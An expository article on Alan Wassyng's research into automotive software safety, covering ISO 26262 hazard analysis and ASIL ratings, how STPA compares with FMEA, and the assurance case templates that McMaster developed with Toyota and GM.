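# Alan Wassyng on automotive software safety, ISO 26262 and work with carmakers

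## Wassyng, his industry partners and what ISO 26262 requires

Alan Wassyng is a software engineer at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. He studies how to build software that people's lives depend on, and how its makers can show a regulator that it is safe enough to use. Much of his work since about 2015 concerns cars. Software now controls a good part of a car's braking, steering and battery charging. Carmakers organise their work on the safety of this software around ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and software systems in road vehicles. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such systems behaving correctly.

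Wassyng worked in nuclear power before he worked on cars. According to his biographical page at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, he was a consultant to the utility Ontario Hydro when it needed a licence for the Darlington nuclear station. He led one of the teams that converted the code of Darlington's first digital shutdown system into function tables so that it could be verified. He later helped write the utility's method for building safety-critical software, and he returned to academia after running a consulting business for 15 years. In 2009 he founded the McMaster Centre for Software Certification (McSCert) with his colleagues Tom Maibaum and Mark Lawford, and became its first director. McSCert's work is based on the view that a rigorous development process cannot guarantee safe software by itself, and that certifiers also need evidence from the code and its documentation.

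### The carmakers

Wassyng did nearly all of his automotive work with others, so most of the claims in it are shared with his collaborators. He argues in his own name mainly in his 2019 lecture slides.

In a September 2016 conference paper, *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 Compliant Process*, Mallya, Pantelic and colleagues (2016) tried STPA, a newer hazard analysis method, on the battery management system of a plug-in hybrid. The system came from "a large automotive OEM" (original equipment manufacturer, meaning a company that sells finished vehicles). They simplified the system for publication and withheld some proprietary details. The paper grew out of a master's thesis of the same title (Mallya, 2015), which Lawford and Wassyng supervised, with money from the Ontario Research Fund and a McMaster scholarship. Neither work names the carmaker.

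Toyota appears by name a year later, in a 2017 paper by Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262* gives rules for rewriting the standard as a safety argument. Three of its six authors worked at Toyota InfoTechnology Center in Mountain View, California, and they are Toyota's visible contribution. The running example is a generic adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and it uses no design data from any Toyota product.

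The longest collaboration is with General Motors. It produced Workflow+, a way of modelling safety processes and deriving the safety argument from the model. McSCert has been developing Workflow+ "in collaboration with GM", according to *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2024). Annable, Bayzat and colleagues argued for basing safety arguments on models in *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). In *Lessons Learned Building a Tool for Workflow+* (2023), Annable, Chiang and colleagues described software they built in a project with, again, "a large automotive OEM", which they do not name but is probably GM. By 2024 the work also covered the effects of design changes, in *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (Annable, Askarpour and colleagues).

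The NRC biography also lists Stellantis (formerly Fiat Chrysler) and the parts maker BorgWarner as partners, and an undated recruiting page from McSCert mentions active projects with GM, Stellantis, Toyota and IBM. Neither list links a carmaker to a particular grant or result. Wassyng and Lawford lead one project described on the recruiting page, a miniature city for one-tenth-scale self-driving cars where students can work on road layouts, lane keeping and over-the-air software updates.

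### What the standard covers

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems, singly or in combination. In its scope statement, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) excludes fire, electric shock, toxicity and similar hazards unless a malfunction directly causes them. The standard therefore covers a battery fire that starts because control software let the pack overcharge, but not one that starts because a collision crushed the pack. ISO also excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has gone wrong. This second exclusion matters a lot for automated driving because a self-driving car can hit somebody while every part of it works as designed.

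No law required carmakers to follow ISO 26262 when Mallya wrote in 2015, but most were moving towards it, and Mallya gives a legal reason. Under German product liability law, which has counterparts elsewhere in the EU, a carmaker is generally liable when a malfunction injures someone, unless the technical state of the art at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. If a court takes the standard as the state of the art, a company that ignored it would struggle to use that defence.

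Chowdhury and colleagues counted 519 requirements in Parts 2 to 9 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and 118 work products, which are the documents and other outputs that a company must produce. The hazard analysis in Part 3 sets the direction for everything else, but it has only 23 requirements. Adaptive cruise control can serve as an example of how the analysis works.

The engineers begin with the item definition. The "item" is the system, or set of systems, to which they are applying the standard, and the definition records what it should do, what it depends on and how it interacts with its surroundings. The team then carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they list the situations a car may be in and the ways the item could misbehave at the level of the whole vehicle. Unintended hard braking, for example, is a hazard, and the combination of that hazard with a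 situation such as dense motorway traffic is a hazardous event.

The team then rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity, from S0 to S3, is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often or how long cars are in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm, with C3 the worst. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Events below A get the label QM, for quality management, and carry no safety requirement under the standard. The ASIL sets how strict the later work must be, so that engineers use their most demanding design and checking methods where a malfunction would do the most damage.

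Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the cruise control shall not brake the car without cause", and the goal has the same ASIL as the event. The last step of the concept phase, the functional safety concept, breaks the goals down into functional safety requirements and assigns these requirements to parts of a preliminary design. For example, one might require the radar unit to flag an implausible reading within a fixed time. Hardware and software development start from the functional safety concept.

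The standard also requires a safety case, an argument with evidence that the item's safety requirements are complete and that the product satisfies them. A company cannot meet this requirement just by filing its work products in one folder. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, explains that a separate argument must also show how each document contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk.

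### Three editions

ISO (2011) limited the first edition to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. ISO (2018) replaced it on 17 December 2018 with a second edition, still in force, that covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is on its way. ISO closed comments on the second working draft of Part 1, the vocabulary, on 3 March 2026. On 14 October 2026 it opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools, and a ballot on the guidelines in Part 10. Both ballots run into January 2027. Part 3 is due to be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". In January 2024 the certification company UL forecast in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* that the new edition would not be published before 2027, which is consistent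 with the ballot dates.

The 2016 battery study and the 2017 Toyota paper address the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, while the later Workflow+ slides cite the 2018 edition. The route from item definition to functional safety concept is the same in both editions. But Part 3 of the 2011 edition included a step, "initiation of the safety lifecycle", that the 2018 edition no longer lists there, so the clause numbers in the older papers do not match the current text.

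### Assurance cases and GSN

A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some critical property, such as safety or security, in a given setting. Wassyng (2019) recalls in *Formal Methods for Certification of Control Software* that before such cases came into use, regulators approved about 20 process documents in advance, audited the development against them, audited the results and watched the tests in the plant. They also received all the developers' documents, but not the reasoning, so they had to work out for themselves why the developers believed the system was safe.

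The most common way to draw an assurance case is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the 1990s. The main claim, or goal, stands at the top. Sub-claims support it, further sub-claims support those, and each branch ends in evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues have an example small enough to write out:

- The ASIL is determined correctly.
  - The severity of potential harm is estimated correctly.
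  - The probability of exposure is estimated correctly.
  - The controllability of the hazardous event is estimated correctly.

In a full case, each of the three lower claims would be supported by evidence such as a record of an independent review. Even this small tree has a gap, because all three estimates can be right and the ASIL still wrong if somebody misreads the table that converts them. The diagram looks complete because nothing in the notation makes the omission stand out.

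Wassyng has mixed feelings about GSN. He says it has had a very positive effect on safety because engineers and students grasp it quickly and it makes them ask important questions they would otherwise have overlooked. His objections, which he labels a personal view, are that experience and taste dictate the shape of the tree, that some concerns cut across many branches, and that people who set out to argue for safety tend to find what they were looking for. He also thinks the notation gives its users false confidence that their reasoning is rigorous. When the design changes, he considers it "difficult to impossible" to trace the effect on the argument. McSCert has devoted much of its later work to fixing this last problem.

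### Two claims at the heart of a safety argument

Wassyng says a safety argument has to establish two claims. The first is that the requirements are correct and complete, including all the safety requirements. The second is that the implementation complies with them, within a stated tolerance. He adds that if developers could do everything perfectly, "this may be enough (Ha!)".

Wassyng distinguishes this from a more popular approach, which is to list the hazards and check that the implementation eliminates or mitigates each one. He gives two reasons why that falls short. First, requirements interact, including safety requirements with ordinary functional ones, so someone who checks hazards one at a time will miss conflicts between requirements that are sensible individually. Second, he feels "very strongly" that the check must also confirm that the system delivers what its users expect,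 because otherwise they will find workarounds that damage the safety built into it. For example, a driver who switches off a lane-keeping system because it tugs at the wheel on every narrow road loses its protection, even if every listed hazard was addressed.

Getting requirements right is harder than it seems. Wassyng gives an example from earlier work on timing with Lawford and another colleague. A controller must send a data packet every 500 milliseconds, give or take 100. An engineer writes the condition as t mod (500 ms ± 100 ms) = 0, where t is the time, meaning that a packet may go out whenever t is a whole multiple of some number between 400 and 600. The first packet can leave between 400 and 600 ms, the second between 800 and 1,200, the third between 1,200 and 1,800, and the fourth between 1,600 and 2,400. From 800 ms onwards the windows cover every instant, so the condition allows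 a packet at any time.

Even without the overlap, the formula is wrong, because it ties the packets to an external clock and the designers wanted each packet timed from the previous one. Ten intervals after a start at zero, a packet that follows the clock arrives between 4,900 and 5,100 ms, whereas one timed from the previous packet can arrive anywhere between 4,000 and 6,000 ms. If a programmer implemented the wrong formula flawlessly, the second claim would hold but the first would fail, and tests against the written requirement would not reveal the failure.

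### Process, people and product

Both claims are about the product, and Wassyng says he spent years promoting that focus. By 2019 he had concluded that it was not enough, and that certifiers need to examine the process, the people and the product. In his view, evidence about the product should come "in addition to, not instead of" evidence about the process and the people, and all the documentation counts as part of the product.

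He seems to have been motivated by a concern about timing. Before a company starts building a system, it wants grounds for believing the system will be safe, but it has no product to inspect. It can only plan how it will write the requirements and validate them (check that they describe the right system), and how it will design the software and verify it (check that it meets the requirements). "Do not do this after the fact!" he warns on his slide. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports that developers do sometimes use GSN after the fact, to document decisions they have already made.

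He then applies hazard analysis to certification itself, looking for points where a single failure would let an unsafe system through. These include relying only on testing, on one expert's opinion, or on the fact that everyone followed the process. His remedies are to add mathematical verification to testing, consult more experts, and analyse the requirements mathematically or simulate them. Chowdhury and colleagues describe ISO 26262 as predominantly process-based, so by Wassyng's test, a record of compliance should not be the only evidence that a system is safe.

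The mathematical remedies take a lot of work because they need requirements in a formal notation, and Wassyng calls writing those "a huge task" for some systems. His solution comes from the Darlington nuclear station, where each of the two shutdown systems has about 35,000 lines of code and the control system has about a million. Because the shutdown systems are physically and logically separate from the control system, engineers can apply the full mathematical methods to them alone. It is less clear how far this approach applies to cars. A reactor's protective system only has to shut the reactor down, but a car at speed on a motorway often has no equally simple safe state.

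## Finding hazards and rating them under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires engineers to look for hazards systematically but lets them choose the method. A note in the 2011 edition lists brainstorming, checklists, quality records, field studies and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, engineers work out how each part or function of a system could fail and what would happen if it did. Fault tree analysis, another long-established technique, works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

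Both techniques look for failures, but a system with a lot of software can cause an accident even when every part works. Mallya gives the example of Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that most likely crashed because components that were working normally interacted in the wrong way. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, a 2026 paper on an MIT website, says such losses are increasing, though broken components still cause many others.

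Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is supposed to catch such cases. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and by 2015 engineers had tried it on spacecraft, medical devices, a nuclear plant and cars. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 does not mention it. Mallya, Wassyng and their colleagues wanted to know whether a carmaker could use STPA and still comply with the standard. To find out, they had to compare how STPA and the standard define terms like "hazard", and much of their criticism of ISO 26262 comes from that comparison.

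### What counts as a hazard

They approve of much in ISO 26262. It treats a vehicle as more than the sum of its parts, works from the top down, and covers safety management and safety culture. They also think it is right not to base risk on the probability of component failure. Engineers can estimate that probability for a relay from years of records, but new software has no such records and fails because of design mistakes, not wear.

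They object mainly to how ISO 26262 defines a hazard. In STPA, a hazard is any system state that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. ISO 26262 counts only potential sources of harm that come from "malfunctioning behaviour", which it defines as "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent". The standard defines neither "unintended behaviour" nor "design intent".

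The meaning of "design intent" matters when the requirements themselves are wrong. If it means the written requirement, a program that follows Wassyng's faulty timing formula exactly has not malfunctioned, and there is no hazard to analyse. There is a hazard if it means what the designers had in mind. Mallya and colleagues lean towards the second reading and think the standard probably covers flawed requirements. In the thesis, Mallya is less sure, because the definitions alone seem to exclude flawed requirements, but a note under "failure" lists incorrect specification as a source of failure. Mallya finds the note confusing and asks for a clearer definition in the next revision.

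It is also unclear whether the driver belongs in the analysis. Mallya asked ISO 26262 experts in different parts of the world and got different answers. The disagreement is odd, because the controllability rating depends on what the driver can do. STPA includes the driver by default, and Mallya did the same.

### How much the ratings depend on judgement

The paper accepts that compliance requires rating severity, exposure and controllability, but calls exposure and controllability "rather subjective" and notes that the industry has no standard way to set them. SAE International, an engineering standards body, had published guidance, but it covered only hazards that involve collisions.

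A small difference in one judgement can change a hazard's ASIL. When none of the ratings is zero, the standard's conversion table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A rating of C2 means that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, and C3 means that fewer can. A severe hazard in a common situation therefore gets ASIL C if the team believes 91% of drivers would cope, but ASIL D if it believes 89% would. Few carmakers can measure driver behaviour that precisely for every hazard.

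Exposure has a different weakness, which is that the rating depends on how finely a team divides driving situations. The standard warns that an overly detailed list of situations can lead to "an inappropriate lowering" of the ASIL. Highway driving, for example, is common, so it rates E4. If a team splits it into highway driving at night, in rain, with a trailer and so on, each situation is rare and gets a lower exposure rating, although the car is no safer.

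Leveson and others have proposed rating hazards by severity alone. Mallya agrees in the thesis that this would be "safer". The 2016 paper, which Wassyng co-authored, mentions the proposal without endorsing it and says only that compliance requires all three ratings. Rating by severity alone would remove the guesswork, but it would probably leave engineers little basis for setting priorities, since almost any loss of control at speed can kill someone.

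### How STPA works

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which something in the system gives a wrong command, or fails to give a right one, and the system enters a dangerous state. The version that Mallya and colleagues used has three steps, numbered 0 to 2.

In Step 0, the analysts name the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They restate each hazard as a safety constraint, so "the car slows down unintentionally" becomes "the car must not slow down unintentionally". Then they draw the control structure, a diagram of which parts command which others and what feedback they get in return.

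In Step 1, they take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA offers four possibilities:

- Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
- Somebody gives it when it is unsafe.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Each unsafe control action that they find leads to a more detailed constraint.

In Step 2, the analysts go round the control loop, from the controller to the actuator, the controlled process and the sensor, looking for possible causes of each unsafe action. Possible causes include old data, a wrong algorithm and a lost message. The analysts write a separate constraint for each cause.

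Mallya and colleagues then went through the concept phase of ISO 26262 output by output, to see what STPA already provides:

| Output under ISO 26262 | What STPA provides |
|---|---|
| Item definition | Extra help, from the control structure |
| Operational situations | Part; the analysts must add an explicit list |
| Vehicle-level hazards | Yes, from Step 0, with more sometimes emerging in Step 1 |
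| Hazardous events | No; the analysts combine hazards with situations |
| Consequences of hazardous events | Part; STPA's accidents are more general |
| Severity, exposure, controllability and ASIL | No; the analysts use the standard's own tables |
| Safety goals | Yes, from the Step 0 constraints |
| Functional safety requirements | Part, from the Step 1 and Step 2 constraints |

STPA only partly covers functional safety requirements because ISO 26262 requires details that STPA does not, such as a safe state and how long the system may tolerate a fault. The main gap is the risk rating, which STPA omits by design. Analysts can add the rating from the standard's tables without changing any step of STPA, so the authors conclude that the method needs only "modest augmentation".

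### The battery example

They illustrate this with the battery management system of a plug-in hybrid, a car with both a combustion engine and a battery pack that the owner can charge from the grid. The system monitors the pack. When another unit, the hybrid powertrain controller, sends a request for power, the system closes switches called contactors to connect the pack to the rest of the car.

The accident is a collision that hurts people. The vehicle-level hazard is unintended deceleration, and the matching hazard in the battery system is a failure to supply power when the car needs it. This is dangerous if the engine is not working, for example with an empty tank, because the car then runs on the battery alone.

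The analysts then add the information that STPA lacks. They choose a situation, driving on a highway, and combine it with the hazard to get a hazardous event, unintended deceleration on a highway. As a result, a fast-moving car behind runs into the slowing one. They rate severity S3 because the injuries could be life-threatening, exposure E4 because highway driving takes up more than 10% of average operating time, and controllability C2 because at least 90% of drivers can usually avoid the harm. The three ratings add up to nine, so the event gets ASIL C. The safety goal, that the battery system must enable power to the vehicle when required, also gets ASIL C.

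Mallya says that these ratings are only examples, since the team lacked the domain expertise to justify them and chose high values to be cautious. The exposure rating is open to argument, because cars spend a lot of time on highways but very little of it with a dead engine. If a team added the dead engine as one more condition of the situation, exposure could fall to E2 (less than 1% of operating time) and the ASIL from C to A. The standard contains a warning about this kind of lowering.

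In Step 1 the analysts consider what happens if the powertrain controller requests power and the battery control module sends the "close contactors" command too late. The car temporarily has no power from either source, so it slows down. The resulting requirement is that the module shall send the command within X milliseconds of receiving the request, with X left unspecified.

Step 2 is to identify why the command might be late. One cause in the 2016 paper is that the module does not have enough resources to process signals at the required speed, and the remedy is that it shall have adequate resources. In the thesis, the cause is that the software task missed its deadline, and the remedy is that the task shall run within X milliseconds. The thesis version mostly repeats the requirement from Step 1. The paper's version is closer to a real cause, but nobody can test for "adequate" until an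 engineer works out the heaviest load the module could face.

The example shows how a hazard can arise even when the battery is charged, the contactors work and the command is correct, but not that only STPA would have found it. Mallya also describes an extended FMEA, which the industrial partner had introduced to the group, that tests every function against seven failure modes. One of these is "too slow", and Mallya uses "close contactors" as one of the functions to illustrate the method. The extended FMEA also has prompts for responses that are too strong, too weak or erratic, which STPA's original four categories do not explicitly cover. Mallya concludes cautiously that, at the very least, STPA is useful in addition to the older methods.

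### Does STPA find more?

The 2016 study shows that STPA and ISO 26262 are compatible. It cannot show that STPA finds more hazards in cars, because the group did not compare its results with a conventional hazard analysis of the same battery system. Mallya had no complete example of an ISO 26262 hazard analysis to compare against, and lists that comparison as future work. The group relies on other people's studies for evidence that STPA finds more hazards.

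One of these came from their own university, where Wassyng supervised Song's (2012) master's thesis, *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*. The thesis applied STPA to one function of a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear station and compared the results with the original FMEA. Mallya and colleagues correctly report that STPA identified more hazards, failure modes and causes, but they omit Song's finding that the additional items "were not significant" and did not affect the conclusions of the original report. STPA also uncovered no hazard that the station's engineers had ignored, since their other safety analyses had already dealt with the extra information. Song still recommends STPA for its clear guidance, but warns that two analysts may draw different control structures and so find different hazards. On this evidence, STPA can find more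 than a single FMEA, but it added little at a plant that several methods had already examined.

The paper cites a controlled experiment on the narrower question of whether STPA is harder to use. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. Three groups of seven used each technique once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). The students' answers showed no significant difference between the techniques in ease of use or understandability. With so few students, this is weak evidence that no difference exists, and the comparison of STPA and FMEA on ease of use came close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.064).

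In the same experiment, an average of 44% of the software safety requirements the groups wrote came from STPA, 33% from FMEA and 23% from fault trees. STPA also took the longest, at 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. The students had two hours for each task, so the groups using STPA nearly ran out of time, and the true gap may be wider. Each average is based on only three group reports, and a count of requirements does not show which ones would prevent an accident.

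Evidence from cars is mixed. Mallya cites a study of electric power steering in which STPA identified 137 causes of accidents and a variant of FMEA identified 95, with some overlap. In another study, General Motors found that the requirements from its own safety process were compatible with those from STPA, which is reassuring but gives little reason to switch. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both techniques to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results.

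Abidi Nasri (2018), in *Application of STPA methodology to an automotive system*, came closest to the comparison that Mallya wanted. This bachelor's thesis built STPA into the concept phase of ISO 26262 for a Daimler cruise control and compared the results with Daimler's earlier analysis. STPA found more causes of accidents, and the thesis calls it feasible, beneficial and easy to learn. This is a second sign that the methods fit together, but it is weak evidence that STPA is better, since the thesis covers one system and only two Daimler experts evaluated it.

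### When carmaker and supplier share the work

STPA has become a normal method in the industry. A December 2025 guide from the German automotive association, VDA (2025), lists it beside HARA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. But in 2016, Mallya and colleagues complained that there were many examples of STPA in cars but no principles for doing it well, especially for choosing how much detail to put in a control loop. That choice becomes harder when several companies build the system.

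Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023), in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, cite this complaint and take it further. Two of the three work at Volvo Cars. They interviewed 14 safety experts with an average of 15 years in the automotive industry and identified five difficulties:

- The vocabularies clash. What STPA calls a "system" is an "item" or vehicle function in ISO 26262, so people disagree about which STPA step belongs to which activity in the standard.
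- STPA expects one open, detailed model, but 12 of the 14 experts said that carmakers and suppliers do not give each other full technical information.
- A supplier often cannot identify the hazards. Twelve experts said that suppliers do not receive the definition of the whole item, and eight said that they usually lack the full list of driving scenarios.
- A supplier cannot draw the whole control structure either. Eleven experts said that it sees only the requirements and information for its own subsystem.
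- Nothing systematically links the carmaker's analysis to the supplier's, so it is hard to trace the effect of a change from one to the other.

In the battery example, a late "close contactors" command is dangerous because the engine, which is outside the battery system, may not be running. A supplier that knew only its own unit might treat the delay as just a nuisance.

Nouri and colleagues propose that the carmaker analyse the whole vehicle function and give its suppliers safety requirements, and that each supplier then start from those requirements and model only its own part. For a camera-based detection unit, this cuts the control structure from eight elements to two. Eleven of the 14 experts preferred the adapted method for such a supplier, without being told which version was the original. However, the supplier depends on the carmaker to have found the right hazards and passed on every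 requirement that follows from them. All the experts came from Swedish industry and judged the method on a hypothetical example. Nouri and colleagues leave a detailed case study to future work.

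## Turning ISO 26262 into an assurance case

Once a carmaker has identified hazards and set safety goals, it has to argue that the finished system deals with them. Wassyng warns against planning for safety only after the fact. In *Assurance Case Templates*, a doctoral thesis Wassyng supervised, Chowdhury (2021) complains that developers often leave assurance cases until then and treat them as paperwork for the regulator. By that point the argument can hardly influence the design, and developers are tempted to accept whatever evidence they happen to have.

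McSCert's answer is the assurance case template, a complete assurance case for a product line. Engineers write it before they build any of the products. In place of evidence, the template describes the evidence the team must supply and the acceptance criteria that evidence must meet, so developers know from the start what they will have to show. Writing the criteria early also limits confirmation bias, because engineers set them before there are any test results.

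Another reason to use a template is that it can be reused. A carmaker that sells adaptive cruise control on many models does not want to write a new argument for each one. With a template, most of the argument already exists, and the engineers mainly have to add the evidence for the new model. According to Chowdhury, this works only if the people who wrote the template foresaw how the products would differ.

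### The ten principles

The 2017 paper by the McMaster and Toyota group explains eight of the ten principles for converting ISO 26262 into a template, and Chowdhury's thesis explains all ten. The table shows how much of the standard the group applied each principle to. "Core" means the 349 requirements in Parts 2 to 7, and "all" means the 519 in Parts 2 to 9.

| Principle | What the template's authors do | Share covered |
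|---|---|---|
| 1. Modelling the standard | Map its processes, documents and definitions | 100% of all requirements |
| 2. Modelling system variability | Record how products in the family differ | 100% of all requirements |
| 3. Flip-It | Turn process steps into claims, in reverse order | 63% of core requirements |
| 4. Conjunctive | Rest one claim on several sub-claims together | 37% of all requirements |
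| 5. Optional Pattern | Include alternative branches, for example for a part bought from a supplier | 9% of all requirements |
| 6. Evidence Specification | Use the standard's own quality criteria as acceptance criteria | 5% of all requirements |
| 7. Evidence Classification | Sort evidence into planning, process, verification and expertise | 75% of work products |
| 8. Completeness Arguments | Argue that nothing important is missing | 1%, of an unclear total |
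| 9. Argument Options | Allow different ways to support a claim, such as testing with or without mathematical proof | 7% of all requirements |
| 10. Feature Options | Add branches for optional product features | 7% of all requirements |

Chowdhury describes Argument Options and Feature Options as special cases of the Optional Pattern, so there are arguably only eight distinct principles.

Modelling the standard and modelling variability are preparation for the assurance case. Under ISO 26262, engineers write documents such as the safety plan and then refine them several times, but an argument has to hold at a single moment, so the team made a list that groups the successive versions of each document. For adaptive cruise control, they also drew a diagram of the possible sensors, controllers and outputs. Every version of the system in the thesis has three modes (cruise, follow and critical),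 and the template allows optional ones.

### From process steps to claims

Under Flip-It, Chowdhury and colleagues turn each of the four steps in Part 3 of the 2011 edition, from item definition to functional safety concept, into a claim and put the last step at the top:

- The team has verified the functional safety concept.
  - The team has verified the safety goals.
    - A safety plan exists, and the team has refined it if necessary.
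      - The team has defined the product as an item.

The order reverses because each step depends on the ones before it. For example, nobody should trust the safety concept for a cruise control if the safety goals it is based on are wrong.

The 2017 paper goes too far, though, in describing the top claim as dependent "solely" on the claim about safety goals. A cruise control team could have the right goal, that the car must not brake without cause, and still have a flawed safety concept because it relies on a radar unit to flag false readings that the unit cannot detect. According to the thesis, which is more careful, authors may have to add further claims and evidence at each level. In its template for a driver assistance system, the claim about the safety concept has three direct sub-claims: the team carried out and evaluated the verification correctly, the concept complies with the safety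 goals, and the concept can mitigate or avoid the hazardous events. Flip-It is probably best understood as a way to get a first draft of an assurance case.

The Conjunctive principle covers claims that need several things at once, in no particular order. The group's example is the claim about the ASIL, which rests on three estimates. Flip-It would have arranged the estimates in a chain, as if the severity estimate supported the exposure estimate. Under the Conjunctive principle, each estimate supports the ASIL claim directly, and the claim and its three estimates stay together when the group reverses a longer sequence.

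The item definition for adaptive cruise control works the same way, with six sub-claims that come straight from a lettered list in Part 3. The definition must adequately describe:

- the system's purpose and functions
- its operational and environmental constraints
- the laws and standards that apply to it
- the behaviour of similar systems
- the assumptions about how it will behave
- the possible consequences if it falls short

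The list is useful because it is hard to skip an entry by accident. But all six claims contain the word "adequately", so the template also needs a way to decide what is adequate.

### What counts as good evidence

That is the purpose of Evidence Specification. One claim in the cruise control template is that the functional safety requirements follow from correct safety goals, belong to identified parts of the preliminary design and have passed verification. To support claims about requirements, the template requires a specification of the technical safety requirements and a report on its quality from reviewers.

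The acceptance criteria for the review come from Part 8 of the standard. Each requirement must be unambiguous and comprehensible, atomic (not divisible into smaller requirements), internally consistent, feasible and verifiable. It must also have a permanent identifier, a status such as "proposed" or "accepted", and an ASIL. A reviewer can check these eight points one by one, which is much better than asking whether the requirements look good.

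The eight points do not include correctness. Wassyng's faulty timing formula, which allowed a controller to send a packet at almost any time, is atomic, feasible and easy to test, and a reviewer who shared its author's misunderstanding could well approve it. The principle also applies to only 5% of requirements, or about 26 of the 519. Elsewhere, Chowdhury writes, the authors often have to rely on their own knowledge of software and safety engineering. For a claim that a team is competent, for example, the thesis proposes checking the members' credentials, their experience and how many similar jobs they have done.

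Completeness is harder to establish. A claim that the team has mitigated all hazards is worth little if the team did not find them all. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore insist on a further claim, that a serious search turned up no additional hazards. Three kinds of sub-claim support it:

- The search was thorough enough to have found more hazards if they existed.
- Its results show that further hazards are unlikely.
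- The people who did the search had the right expertise.

In the thesis, the extra search is a second hazard analysis using STPA. More generally, Chowdhury wants authors to honestly try to refute their own claim of completeness and report that the attempt failed. This is a good rule that a team could apply to almost any claim in a safety argument. However, it cannot prove that the list is complete, because both methods can miss the same hazard, especially if the same people use them.

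Chowdhury accepts that nobody can guarantee completeness in general, and distinguishes three situations. Nobody knows the full set of hazards, so the best available argument is a documented search for them and a list of answered objections. Engineers know the full set of software input combinations but cannot test them all, so they have to justify a smaller selection. Sometimes the set is known and manageable. For example, if engineers write a requirement as a table of mathematical conditions, they can check that the conditions cover every input and never overlap.

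### What the coverage figures mean

Chowdhury and colleagues applied Flip-It to 218 of the 349 core requirements, which they give as 63%, and the Conjunctive principle to 192 of all 519, or 37%. Several principles can apply to one clause, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The researchers had found no requirement they could not include in the template.

The 1% for Completeness Arguments cannot be right as stated. The table in the paper gives its base as the 23 requirements on hazard analysis and risk assessment, but one requirement out of 23 would be 4%. The thesis repeats the figure, but it also applies the principles to SAE J3061, a guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity, and the results suggest where the error came from. There, Chowdhury gives the coverage of this principle as 2% of the threat analysis requirements. The guidebook has only one such requirement, but one out of its total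 of 53 requirements is 2%. The base for ISO 26262 was therefore probably all 519 requirements, so 1% would mean between three and seven of them.

The results for SAE J3061 are otherwise similar, with 66% for Flip-It and 43% for the Conjunctive principle, and Chowdhury again found that every requirement fit. This suggests that the principles apply to more than one standard, but the evidence is not strong because SAE J3061 is a companion to ISO 26262 and is organised similarly.

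Full coverage is also unsurprising, because anybody can rewrite "the team shall do X" as the claim "the team did X adequately". The figures are evidence that the conversion is systematic, but not that the resulting argument would convince a sceptic.

### Safety or only compliance?

An assurance case that engineers build clause by clause from a process standard is mainly an argument that they followed the standard. It is also an argument for safety only if following the standard makes a car safe. Chowdhury writes that people widely assume a good process leads to a good product, "but it is often not true".

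The thesis partly deals with the problem at the top of its template for driver assistance systems. The main claim there is about the product, that the system does what its users require and does not harm the safety of the vehicle over its lifetime. Six claims support it:

- The requirements are valid.
- The implementation meets them.
- The system stays safe through production and maintenance.
- The company controls its configurations.
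- The company manages changes.
- The system operates within its assumptions.

The first two are close to Wassyng's own two claims about what a safety argument must establish. The claim about operating assumptions does not come from ISO 26262. Chowdhury added it because a driver assistance system can become unsafe when someone uses it in conditions its designers did not intend. McSCert's template therefore had to go beyond the standard to argue for safety.

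Birch and colleagues (2013) want an ISO 26262 safety case to include a product-based rationale, an explanation of why the particular design is safe. According to the 2017 paper, they used fragments of assurance cases to show that such a safety case can still comply with the standard. For the cruise control, a process argument would be that qualified people rated the hazard of unintended braking and reviewed the resulting requirements. A product argument would explain how the car detects a false radar reading, how quickly it releases the brakes, and why that is quick enough for the driver behind.

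The two approaches are compatible, and a carmaker needs both. The template is good for making sure nobody forgets a clause, and it shows engineers the reasoning implicit in ISO 26262 clearly enough for them to criticise it. But an engineer could fill in much of it without ever giving the explanation that Birch and colleagues ask for. Someone would have to make that explanation a requirement in the acceptance criteria, and the standard supplies few of those.

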